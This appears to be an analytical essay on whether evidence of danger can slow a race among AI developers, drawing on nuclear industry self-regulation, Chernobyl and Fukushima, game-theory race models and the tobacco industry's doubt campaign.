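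The utilities also acted without waiting for a law, and within the year they had founded INPO, a non-profit that sends experts, many from other plants, to inspect its members' reactors. By 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors about every two years. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence to harsh reviews that stay private and to the involvement of chief executives. The chairman of one large power company said he always knew what was going on at his nuclear plant but knew less about some of his other stations.

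In 2026 the head of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, described inspections by the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as far more intrusive than his agency's (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). He was using the industry's safety culture to justify fewer federal inspections, so he had a reason to praise it. But Wolak and Taylor, who compared how nuclear power and finance manage risk, also credit INPO with close monitoring and strong incentives to reduce danger.

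### Why utilities could police one another

The utilities had a direct interest in one another's safety. Camacho writes that INPO was founded on the belief that a single accident could ruin every nuclear company. A careful utility could lose its reactors because of a careless one, so it had reason to pay for inspections of other utilities' plants. Insurers strengthened this incentive, because they use INPO's standards to help decide whether to cover a plant and what to charge. The regulator did too, because it could shut a plant down and it let INPO take over some of its responsibility for training.

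It also helped that the utilities hardly competed. Most had their own territories and charged rates that state regulators set to cover their costs. A utility that spent more on safety could usually recover the money from its customers, who couldn't switch to another supplier. It also lost no business by sharing a useful discovery with another utility.

The oil industry shows how much harder this is for competitors. In 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed 11 workers and started an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling listed nine decisions that had increased the risk even though safer alternatives existed. At least seven of those decisions had saved time. The commission recommended a body similar to INPO, separate from the industry's lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute,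 with audits that companies would report to their insurers. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* supported the idea but warned that cooperation among rival oil companies raises antitrust problems and could expose their trade secrets. The industry created a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute.

Competition is now testing INPO too. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. The programme had set a target of 4 July 2026 for starting reactors. One start-up told him it was too early to commit, which is reasonable for a company that doesn't yet know how the regulator will treat small reactors. INPO was also talking to many other newcomers. Still, few of these start-ups had joined, while all the established utilities were members, even though an accident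 could hurt them all.

Devanney, a critic of INPO, gives another reason for newcomers to hesitate. He argues that the large utilities control INPO and have little interest in helping new competitors, and that INPO has become bloated and obsessed with paperwork because it has no competition. If he is right, a club of leading AI developers could use safety standards in the same way against smaller rivals.

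AI developers share some of the conditions that made the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) possible. They are few, and a serious accident at one could bring regulation on the rest. But their customers can switch, so an accident that embarrasses one developer may send business to another, and no regulator sets their prices to cover the cost of caution. INPO also made it safer to run reactors that the utilities wanted to keep running. Even a faithful copy of it for AI would therefore probably lead to more safety spending and better safeguards, but would be less likely to stop anyone from building the next model.

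### Chernobyl and Fukushima

Unlike Three Mile Island, Chernobyl led to new treaties. After the Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, fallout spread across Europe, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it two days later, before the Soviet government had admitted anything. Within five months, governments had agreed on two binding conventions. One requires a country to notify others of an accident whose effects might cross its borders, and the other arranges assistance. Nuclear operators around the world also formed an association modelled on INPO.

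The disaster at Fukushima in Japan in 2011 received the same top rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents, but governments responded together only with a non-binding action plan. The severity of an accident evidently doesn't determine what governments agree to. A comparison of these accidents with COVID-19 and the discovery of the ozone hole, another warning that led to a treaty, proposes five conditions that make an international agreement more likely:

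1. An institution with technical expertise and diplomatic standing already exists.
2. The cause is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. Countries' political interests point the same way.
5. Someone has a workable solution ready.

Chernobyl met all of these conditions. The International Atomic Energy Agency could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union was already a member. The fallout could be traced to a particular reactor, and countries had no duty to warn their neighbours, which was an obvious gap to fill. By the time of Fukushima, that gap had been filled for 25 years. COVID-19 did immense harm across borders, but governments argued about its origin and competed for vaccines.

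The conditions come from a handful of cases, and the comparison itself presents them as a rough guide. The fourth condition is nearly the same as the claim that countries agree when they want to. The Chernobyl conventions also required little of governments, which promised to share information and help after an accident but did not have to close any reactors or stop building new ones. An agreement to hold back AI development would require much more. Germany chose to close all its nuclear plants after Fukushima, but no international agreement required it to.

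### What a warning shot would need

A framework published on LessWrong in 2026 lists eight features that a warning shot must have to lead to effective action against superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human.

| Feature | What it requires | How an event could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Defenders use AI to fix weaknesses before attackers find them |
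| Timely | There is still time to prevent the larger harm | A pandemic occupies governments while AI development continues |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | A cyberattack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, but only for hours |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Armed robots spread gradually through a war |
| Unexpected | It goes beyond what people thought plausible | Experts and films have predicted cyberattacks for years |
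| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | A virus may carry no sign that AI helped to design it |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | They want more AI to defend themselves |
| Response available | A policy and its advocates are ready | Governments choose an easier policy that doesn't address the danger |

If each of the eight features had an independent 80% chance of being present, an event would have all of them only about 17% of the time. The features aren't independent, since a sudden event is more likely to be visceral. But the framework's own examples suggest that some of them conflict. A pandemic would be visceral but hard to attribute to AI, and it would give people a reason to want AI's help with vaccines. Cyberattacks are easier to attribute, but they are no longer very surprising, and AI is useful for stopping them.

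The framework sets a high bar for success because it comes from advocates of an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI. By that standard, a warning shot that led AI companies to found their own equivalent of INPO would probably count as a failure. The framework's eight features also mostly concern what the public and governments notice, but an internal log that nobody else saw might convince a developer's leaders without any visceral event. None of the features measures what the developer would lose to its rivals by acting on such evidence.

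## How a race changes what evidence is worth to a developer

Suppose two developers believe the evidence, agree on how large the danger is and don't care what anyone thinks of them. They might still keep racing, and a simple game-theory model shows why.

### A game with two firms

Each firm decides whether to race or pause without knowing what the other will do. The prize is worth 100. If both firms race, each has an even chance of winning it, and a firm that races alone is sure to win. If both pause, they get 50 each with no risk of catastrophe. If either races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe, in which neither gets the prize and both lose 200, even if one of them paused.

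On average, the firms can therefore expect:

- 50(1 − p) − 200p each if both race
- 100(1 − p) − 200p for a firm that races alone, and −200p for the rival that paused
- 50 each if both pause

| This firm | Its rival | Payoff to this firm at p = 0.05 | Payoff to this firm at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | 37.5 | −25 |
| Pauses | Races | −10 | −60 |
| Races | Pauses | 85 | 10 |
| Pauses | Pauses | 50 | 50 |

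When the risk is 5%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm does better by racing whatever its rival does, earning 85 instead of 50 if the rival pauses and 37.5 instead of −10 if the rival races. Both firms therefore race and earn 37.5 each, though they would each earn 50 if both paused.

At 30% it becomes an assurance game. Each firm prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will, because racing alone now earns only 10. If it expects the other to race, it still does better by racing, because it loses 25 instead of 60.

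If its rival is racing, a firm faces the same expected loss of 200p whether or not it races, so the size of the loss doesn't affect its choice. Racing gives it a half-chance at the prize, which makes racing better by 50(1 − p). That advantage is 47.5 at a 5% risk of catastrophe and 35 at a 30% risk, and it stays above zero until catastrophe is certain.

If the rival pauses, the loss does matter, because the firm can avoid it by pausing too. Racing then gains 50 − 300p, which is negative once p exceeds 1/6, or about 17%. If the loss were 2,000, the threshold would be about 2.4%.

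Evidence that convinced both firms the risk was 30% rather than 5% would therefore make a joint pause stable, because neither could gain by breaking it, but pausing alone would still not be worthwhile for either firm.

Most firms would be unsure whether their rival would pause. In this game, a firm should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is greater than (1 − p)/5p. This threshold is 80% when the risk is 20%, about 47% when the risk is 30%, and 20% when the risk is 50%. Stronger evidence of danger reduces how much the firms need to trust each other, but they still need some trust, which is hard to build when they can't see what the other is doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of an AI research race, assumes that a firm's internal capabilities become visible to its rival only after a delay. A firm that paused might then not learn for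 some time that it had paused alone.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The cancellation holds only if one firm's pause leaves the total risk unchanged while its rival keeps racing. Suppose instead that each racing firm has its own independent chance p of causing the catastrophe. With two racers and p at 30%, the total risk is 51%, and each firm expects to lose 77.5. A firm that drops out expects to lose 60. Pausing alone becomes the better choice once p exceeds 20%, so evidence alone can persuade a firm to pause if the firm believes its own work adds substantially to the danger. A developer that thinks others would soon build the same system anyway has less reason to believe this.

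The result also changes if the harm falls only on the firm that causes it. Keep the total risk at p, and assume that when both firms race, each is equally likely to be the one responsible. Each then expects 50 − 150p, while a firm that pauses expects 0. A firm whose rival is racing therefore does better to pause when p exceeds one third. This is closer to the case of an ordinary dangerous product, where a company can protect itself from an accident by not selling the product.

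The firms may also disagree about the evidence. If one believes the risk is 30% and the other still believes it is 5%, the unconvinced firm will race whatever the other does. The convinced firm can work this out and does better by racing too, even though it expects to lose 25, so evidence that convinces only one firm does not stop the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even people who are trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. Legible evidence is especially useful when firms may disagree, because each needs to know that its rival has also been convinced.

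Finally, each firm may think that it is the safer one. Suppose a firm puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it wins the race and 20% if its rival wins. If the rival is racing, racing is better than pausing by 55. If a worrying discovery then doubles both estimates, the advantage of racing rises to 60, because the estimated risk grows by 20 percentage points if the rival wins and only 10 if the firm does. The same discovery makes racing against a paused rival unprofitable, so it would strengthen an existing joint pause but speed up the race if there were no pause.

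### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives the cancellation in a richer model, first posted in December 2025. Two rivals, which could be countries or companies, are developing AGI. Its value, V, changes unpredictably over time. The side that deploys it first pays a cost I and takes most of the value, leaving the other with a share S that Tan expects to be close to zero. The system turns out to be safe with probability π, which increases with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, both sides lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

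- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Each side deploys as soon as leading is worth more than following. The expected loss, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a side leads or follows, so it doesn't affect that choice, and the leader deploys when V reaches I/((1 − 2S)π). But the leader expects to break even only when V reaches (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which is higher when the potential loss is large. Tan calls the gap between these two values the suicide region. Inside it, a side deploys even though it expects to lose, because it expects to lose more if its rival goes first.

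For example, suppose the cost is 10, the loss is 200, the chance of safety is 80% and the follower's share is zero. The leader deploys once AGI is worth 12.5, although deploying has a negative expected payoff until AGI is worth 62.5. Doubling the loss to 400 raises the 62.5 threshold to 112.5 but leaves the 12.5 threshold unchanged, so the suicide region grows without delaying deployment.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, waiting doesn't protect a developer from a rival's mistake.

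Tan concludes that a warning shot is unlikely to make a decisive difference unless it changes the payoffs. It might persuade everyone that the loss would be larger than they thought, but that number cancels. If each side also considers itself the safer one, a warning shot would speed up the race. It would help if it were bad enough to make governments impose one of two remedies:

- The side that deploys first puts up a large sum beforehand and forfeits it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The penalty can't wait for the catastrophe, since there might be nobody left to collect it. Because only the leader pays, this cost doesn't cancel. To match what would be best for both sides together, the sum would have to be 2D, which Tan accepts is impossible if D is the cost of global ruin. A smaller sum would still delay deployment somewhat.
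- The winner shares the prize. If the loser is guaranteed half, there is no advantage in going first. The same is true in the simple game, where equal sharing would leave a firm with nothing to gain by racing against a racer, and a joint pause would be better for both at any risk above zero.

The model slightly understates the effect of a warning shot, because an accident can also change people's estimates of how likely the system is to fail. If the chance of safety in the example fell from 80% to 40%, the leader would wait until AGI was worth 25 instead of 12.5. The leader would deploy somewhat later, but deploying would now not be worthwhile until the value reached 325.

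A more important limit is that Tan compares only leading and following, leaving out the case in which neither side deploys. Abraham, Kavner and Moon included mutual restraint in a 2025 RAND study and found that it could be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI outweighed the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes rivals who have not yet started racing, whereas in a race already under way each side has to assume that the other will keep going.

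The two results are consistent. In the simple game at a 30% risk, Tan describes a firm that is sure its rival will race, while the RAND study describes two firms that might still stop together. Tan expects voluntary pause agreements to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But in an assurance game the payoffs already favour a joint pause, so an agreement could work if each firm could check that the other was keeping it.

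### Information about rivals

Checking on a rival can also reveal how close it is to winning. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how careful to be. Its score is its ability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's precautions determine the chance that its AI is safe.

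They found that disaster was least likely when the teams knew nobody's ability, including their own. Take two teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, with abilities that can differ by up to twice what a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. Their formulas then give these risks:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 33% |
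| Both teams' abilities | 42% |

When each team knows only its own ability, a weak team cuts its precautions to make up for its weakness. When everyone's ability is known, the leading team cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close behind. With five teams, the risk rises to 60% when no team knows any team's ability, even its own, and to 67% in each of the other two cases. But if teams mind losing less and cutting precautions brings a large advantage, knowing everyone's ability can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

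The result concerns information about ability, so it is not an argument against telling developers that their systems are dangerous. In practice, information about ability is hard to separate from information about danger. When a developer reads that a rival's new model can break into well-protected computers, it learns both that such models are dangerous and that it is behind.

Tan expects monitoring to have a similar mixed effect. A leader that can see its rival is years behind can slow down without losing its lead, but near the end of the race, a side that sees it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system.

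### Knowing where the danger begins

A different set of experiments, designed with climate change in mind, tested what people do when they can avoid a shared disaster only by contributing enough as a group. Each member decides how much of their own money to spend on preventing the disaster, and if the total falls short of a threshold, everyone suffers a large loss.

Earlier research found that uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be doesn't affect cooperation, while uncertainty about the threshold that triggers it makes cooperation collapse. Theory predicted a sharp dividing line, with groups succeeding when uncertainty about the threshold is small and failing when it is large. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, and their experiment strongly supported it.

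A made-up example shows where such a line could come from. Someone has promised $10 toward a group fund to prevent a disaster that would cost each member $50, and is thinking of keeping the money. If the group has promised exactly the amount needed, keeping the $10 causes the disaster, so even a selfish person does better to pay. If the amount needed could be anywhere within a $200 range, keeping the $10 raises the chance of disaster by only 5 percentage points. That costs the person $2.50 on average, so they keep the money, and so does everyone else. If scientists narrow the range to $40, keeping the $10 raises the chance by 25 points and costs $12.50 on average, so paying is worthwhile again.

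Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but the warning still has some value. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is no threshold, though usually not enough to prevent the disaster.

If developers behave the same way, research that shows where the danger begins would be more useful than research that shows how terrible the result could be. A test that reliably identified the level of ability at which a system could escape control would give every developer the same limit to stay below. Most warnings about AI are much vaguer. The people in these experiments also had less reason to cross the threshold than developers in a race do, because they were sharing a cost and nobody could win a prize by pushing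 the group over it.

### An experiment with an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which people competed for a prize. Each played a technology company racing against one other person. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and included 338 of them in their main analysis.

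In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a £2 prize, or the two split it if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that depended on their group.

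| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | How often they chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

The results did not support two of the researchers' predictions. People facing a 90% maximum risk did not play significantly more safely than people facing 60%, and people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. People in a 10% group, which the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe somewhat more often.

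After these predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their opponent. In one analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. In the type of analysis the researchers had originally planned, which allowed for differences between pairs, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

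The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind went with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe, equivalent to a change from a 50% chance to about 57%. A player would fall one step behind by choosing Safe twice while the opponent chose Unsafe. This result only just reached significance (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates went in the opposite direction, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again.

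The experiment is more informative about evidence than about falling behind. Participants saw their own risk on the screen in every round, so nobody had to interpret anything or trust an expert, and raising the maximum from 60% to 90% still had no visible effect. The setback was also private, since it could hit only a winner, and playing safely made it less likely, so the cancellation doesn't explain why people took the risk. But participants played for a few pounds in a session of about 20 minutes, and a company's board would presumably think harder about a 90% chance of losing everything. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely they would have played without one.

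### Does anyone have to race?

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, questioned whether AI development is an arms race at all. In her version of the game, a side loses 1 by building and takes 10 from the other if it builds alone. With no risk of catastrophe, each side should build. If building is certain to destroy everything, neither side should build, even if the other does, because it would lose the extra 1 and die anyway. At a 50% risk, each side should do whatever the other does.

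The case where disaster is certain differs slightly from the simple game above, in which racing itself carries no penalty. With a penalty of 5, racing against a racing rival would stop being worthwhile at a risk of 90%. Somebody who is nearly sure that AI would kill everyone therefore has no reason to race, and Grace thinks that spreading good information could be enough to coordinate people who all believe this. Few developers are that pessimistic, though, and at the risks many of them talk about, their decision still depends on what they expect their rivals to do.

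Grace's stronger point is that a firm that holds back can spend the time on safety work that also helps its rival. She built a spreadsheet model in which the rival puts all its effort into racing and half of the firm's safety work also benefits the rival. With the numbers she chose, the firm should put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because making the rival safer is worth more than an even chance of winning unsafely. She stressed that her models were flawed and that the answer depended heavily on the numbers.

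The simple game gives the same result if a pause can reduce the rival's risk. At a 30% risk, a firm that races against a racer expects to lose 25. If it paused and its safety work brought the rival's risk below 12.5%, it would expect to lose less. This is a demanding condition, since the rival would have to use the work, which would have to remove more than half the danger. But it means that a discovery that comes with an easy fix can be worth much more to a developer than one that only reveals a problem.

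*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to another assumption, that a firm or country can take its rival's choice as given. It argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The copying in the 2026 experiment loosely fits this second claim. If a visible pause makes a rival more likely to pause, a developer has a reason to pause first that a game with one simultaneous choice can't capture. Pausing first would still be a risk, because the rival might not follow.

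### Evidence that slows only the cautious

A more troubling objection is that evidence could make things worse. Grace reports the writer Scott Alexander's argument that criticising AI companies would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful ones, so reckless ones would win the race. Safety research could have the same effect. When researchers show that another safeguard is necessary, cautious developers adopt it and slow down, while reckless ones ignore it. If investors and engineers then move to whoever is ahead, the gap between the developers grows.

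Suppose a cautious firm's AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a reckless firm's a 40% chance, and each firm is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is 25%. New evidence then persuades the cautious firm to add safeguards that halve its AI's risk to 5% but also halve its chance of finishing first to 25%. The overall risk rises to about 31%, even though the cautious firm's AI is safer and the reckless firm's is unchanged. If the evidence instead persuades the cautious firm to drop out, the overall risk rises to 40%.

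The result depends on how much the safeguards slow the firm down. If the firm still finished first at least 43% of the time, the safeguards would leave everyone safer. The objection is strongest when safeguards cause a long delay, and fairly weak against precautions that take a few days or that customers welcome. The objection also assumes that the reckless firm learns nothing from the research and that no government makes it adopt the same safeguards.

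OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 suggests that a company's level of caution may change over time. A developer therefore can't rely on its rivals' reputations alone to guess whether they will respond to a piece of evidence.

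## Tobacco: competitors who united against the evidence

A firm in a race has to guess how its rivals will respond to evidence of danger. The leading American cigarette makers removed that uncertainty in December 1953, when their executives met at a New York hotel and agreed to fight the evidence together.

### The evidence by 1953

Between 1922 and 1947, yearly deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 to 9,287. Better diagnosis probably explained part of the rise, and researchers suspected exhaust fumes, road tar and tobacco of causing the rest. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) tested these ideas with a case-control study, which compares the pasts of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't.

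Doll and Hill's interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals and 709 patients of the same sex and about the same age who had other illnesses. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 other men, so the odds of being a smoker were about 14 times as high among the men with lung cancer. The risk also rose with the number of cigarettes smoked. Doll and Hill estimated, in figures they admitted were speculative, that people who smoked about 35 a day had 49 times the risk of non-smokers. However, smokers who inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than those who didn't, which did not fit the other results.

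In the United States, the medical student Ernst Wynder and the prominent surgeon Evarts Graham published similar results that year. Of 605 men with lung cancer, 51.2% smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 19.1% of other hospital patients of the same ages. In *When truth is unwelcome*, Thun puts the relative risk in this study at nearly 7, which he considers too high to dismiss as bias.

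Many doctors were still unconvinced. Thun points out that most of them smoked. So did Doll and Hill, who had expected cars and road tar to be the more likely cause of lung cancer. Graham gave up cigarettes in 1951 and died of the disease six years later. Doctors had these doubts before the companies organised any resistance, so the companies had a willing audience when they did.

Graham, Wynder and their assistant Adele Croninger then collected tar from a smoking machine and painted it on the backs of 81 mice three times a week. According to Becker Medical Library's *The Great American Smokeout*, 44.4% of the mice developed skin cancer. The experiment tested mouse skin rather than human lungs, but it filled a gap in the evidence. Time's *Beyond Any Doubt* explained that nobody had known of a cancer-causing agent in tobacco smoke, and that researchers had been careful to claim only a correlation.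 Graham now said the experiments had proved "beyond any doubt" that something in the smoke could produce cancer.

### The Plaza Hotel and the "Frank Statement"

About two weeks after Graham's remark appeared, the heads of most of the large cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel and sought help from John Hill, who ran a public relations firm. CNNMoney (2006) reported that Gladys Kessler, the judge who later decided the federal government's case against the industry, dated the companies' conspiracy from this meeting. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, because they could use it to create doubt.

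In January 1954 the industry published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". *TIRC Announced*, a summary in an archive of industry documents, lists 14 companies and trade associations behind the statement and puts its reach at more than 400 newspapers and 43 million people. The sponsors announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee and accepted people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business".

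They also claimed, in the text that PBS published, that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities did not agree on one, that nobody had proved cigarettes were among them, and that the statistics could apply equally to many other aspects of modern life. The first claim was true but beside the point, since a disease can have several causes. The last did not account for Doll and Hill's finding that the risk rose steadily with the number of cigarettes smoked, which some other aspect of modern life would have to explain.

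The claim about disagreement had some truth in 1954, since Kessler found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) that scientists did not reach a consensus until 1964. But she also found that the companies acknowledged the link between smoking and disease in internal documents while jointly denying it. The case record is unusually full. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016) describes a nine-month trial and more than 4,000 findings of fact.

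### How a doubt campaign works

A doubt campaign is an organised effort by an industry to make settled or strong evidence look unsettled. A 1969 memo from Brown & Williamson, one of the large cigarette makers, described the work in the language of marketing. "Doubt is our product", its author wrote. The customer was the general public, and the competition was the set of facts about cigarettes that people already believed. The method has roughly five steps:

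1. Keep the question open. The company doesn't have to prove that its product is safe, only to stop people from feeling sure that it is dangerous. In a court filing, the US Department of Justice used the phrase "open question strategy" for the approach in a January 1968 memo by Addison Yeaman, a Brown & Williamson lawyer.
2. Pay for research through a body that looks independent. The science can be sound, so long as most of it concerns something other than whether the product kills people. The industry's committee did not have to learn this from scratch. In 1954 it hired the sugar industry's first scientific director, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.
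3. Find experts who disagree, and keep the connection quiet. Kessler's opinion covers "special accounts" for research under the control of the industry's lawyers, and a programme for developing witnesses. In the 1980s the academic J. J. Boddewyn put his name to reports against advertising bans without disclosing his ties to the industry. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* traces the reports to the company.
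4. Repeat the disagreement. Press officers send it to journalists, who usually want to quote both sides.
5. Offer voluntary measures before legislators impose compulsory ones. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document which showed that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements were ineffective and promoted them to head off regulation.

More evidence does not automatically defeat a campaign of doubt, because almost every study leaves something unexplained. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who advised British tobacco manufacturers, emphasized Doll and Hill's odd result about inhaling. Such a campaign can work just by giving smokers a reason to put off quitting and politicians a reason to put off a vote. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* describes the method as a playbook for other industries, and oil companies were among those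 that adopted it.

### Competing on health, then avoiding the subject

Before the Plaza meeting, competition between cigarette companies had been drawing attention to the dangers of smoking. Companies advertised their brands as easier on the throat than their rivals'. In 1952 Lorillard launched Kent and sold its filter, which contained asbestos, as protection for smokers' health. Such advertisements reminded smokers that cigarettes might harm them. In notes from the time, Hill's firm recorded the executives admitting that their own advertising and competitive practices had helped to create the health problem, by which they meant the scare.

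The tobacco companies faced a prisoner's dilemma. Each could win customers by claiming its cigarettes were the safest, but if they all did, smokers might conclude that cigarettes were dangerous. The public was better off when the companies competed, at least if the claims were true.

The companies kept competing at first. In the late 1950s they made rival claims about how little tar their brands delivered, a contest the trade called the tar derby. Filter cigarettes grew from a tiny share of sales to about half by the end of the decade. Smokers had little way to judge the claims, and Consumer Reports (1955) ran its own laboratory tests because it found no reliable figures.

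The derby ended in 1960, when the companies agreed with the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer regulator, to drop tar and nicotine claims from their advertising, so the industry didn't suppress this contest by itself. The regulator had a fair reason to want it over. Low-tar cigarettes were less of an improvement than they sounded, because smokers compensate by inhaling more deeply or smoking more. In 2006 Kessler ordered the companies to stop calling cigarettes "light" or "low tar", as California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* reported.

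There is also some evidence that the companies had an understanding not to do biological research in their own laboratories. In November 1968 a Philip Morris memo argued that the company needed to do such research itself. It referred to a "gentleman's agreement" in the industry and expressed suspicion that some other companies were expanding their in-house work anyway. If there was a pact, its members already doubted one another. R.J. Reynolds closed its animal laboratory, which staff called the Mouse House, in 1970. Philip Morris acquired a laboratory in Germany soon afterwards.

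Fear of lawsuits could have produced much of this without a pact. If a company discovered how its product causes cancer, smokers could use that research against it in court. Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009) quotes Kessler's finding that companies suppressed research to protect themselves from litigation and regulation. A trade article in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought* (2025) described attorneys as the "final censor" of the industry's efforts on health.

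Liggett, one of the smaller companies, ran into both problems. In the 1970s its scientists added palladium and a magnesium compound to tobacco to make a cigarette called XA, whose tar caused far fewer tumours on mice. Liggett never sold it. James Mold, who helped run the project, later testified that the company's lawyers worried about what XA would imply about Liggett's other brands. He also testified that Liggett's president had spoken of a threat from Philip Morris to "clobber" the company if it went ahead. The second claim is hearsay, and Liggett had commercial and scientific explanations for its decision. But the lawyers' worry makes sense even without a threat. A firm with 3% of the market could expect a safer brand to take nearly all of its customers from rivals, which is a strong reason to launch one, but the firm would still be liable for every ordinary cigarette it had ever sold.

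Makers of other tobacco products could make the comparison too. *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning that smokeless tobacco is not a safe alternative to cigarettes* finds that cigarette makers disliked a campaign for a smokeless brand because it seemed to "denigrate" cigarettes. An anonymous reviewer, citing someone involved, told the study's author that a cigarette company had insisted on this warning. The reviewer's account is weak evidence, but it fits the pattern.

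### Warnings and the end of television advertising

The Surgeon General, who speaks for the US government on public health, asked ten experts to review the research. He first let interested organisations, including the tobacco lobby, veto candidates, which made the result much harder to call biased. In January 1964, according to the Life article in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*, the committee unanimously named cigarettes as a major cause of lung cancer and chronic bronchitis.

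Congress passed a law in 1965 that put a warning on every cigarette packet, and the warning turned out to be useful to the companies. Philip Morris USA and R.J. Reynolds (2015) were still arguing in court that a 1969 amendment prevented a plaintiff from calling the warnings after July 1969 inadequate. But companies could still be sued for lying, because the Supreme Court allowed smokers to bring fraud and conspiracy claims in 1992, as Wikipedia's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* explains.

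Cigarette advertising on American television and radio ended in January 1971. The companies had offered in 1969 to withdraw their advertisements if Congress protected them from antitrust law. No company wanted to withdraw alone and lose the audience to a rival, but withdrawing together would save them all money. It would also end most of the free anti-smoking messages that stations had been running in reply. Their support for a rule that bound everyone is therefore weak evidence that they had accepted the case against smoking.

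### Why Liggett broke with the others

For decades the companies refused to settle with smokers who sued, and juries tended to think that smokers had known the risk. In 1994 states began suing to recover what they had spent on treating poor patients, and the companies couldn't argue that a state had chosen to smoke. Thousands of pages of leaked Brown & Williamson documents became public the same year, so lawyers could show what executives had known as well as that cigarettes were harmful.

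In March 1996 Liggett settled with five states. A year later it settled with about twenty more, admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and handed over internal documents. Liggett had also differed from the other companies at the beginning, when it did not sign the Frank Statement because it preferred to ignore the controversy.

The scientific evidence had hardly changed in those years, but Liggett's position had. CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* gives Liggett's market share as 2.4%. One large verdict, or just the cost of defending so many cases, could have put it out of business. The states wanted a witness from inside the industry, so they offered good terms to the first company to cooperate. Payments would depend on the company's profits, and Liggett's were small. Liggett's controlling shareholder, Bennett LeBow, was also trying to gain control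 of RJR Nabisco, and a settlement that might cover a merger partner made his plan more attractive. Kessler later found that Liggett had left the conspiracy in 1997, and she exempted it from her orders.

After Liggett broke with the other tobacco companies, they had less to gain from staying silent. By June 1997 the big companies had negotiated a national deal, which failed in Congress. In November 1998 they signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, promising to pay about $206 billion over 25 years. They also accepted limits on marketing and closed their joint research and lobbying bodies.

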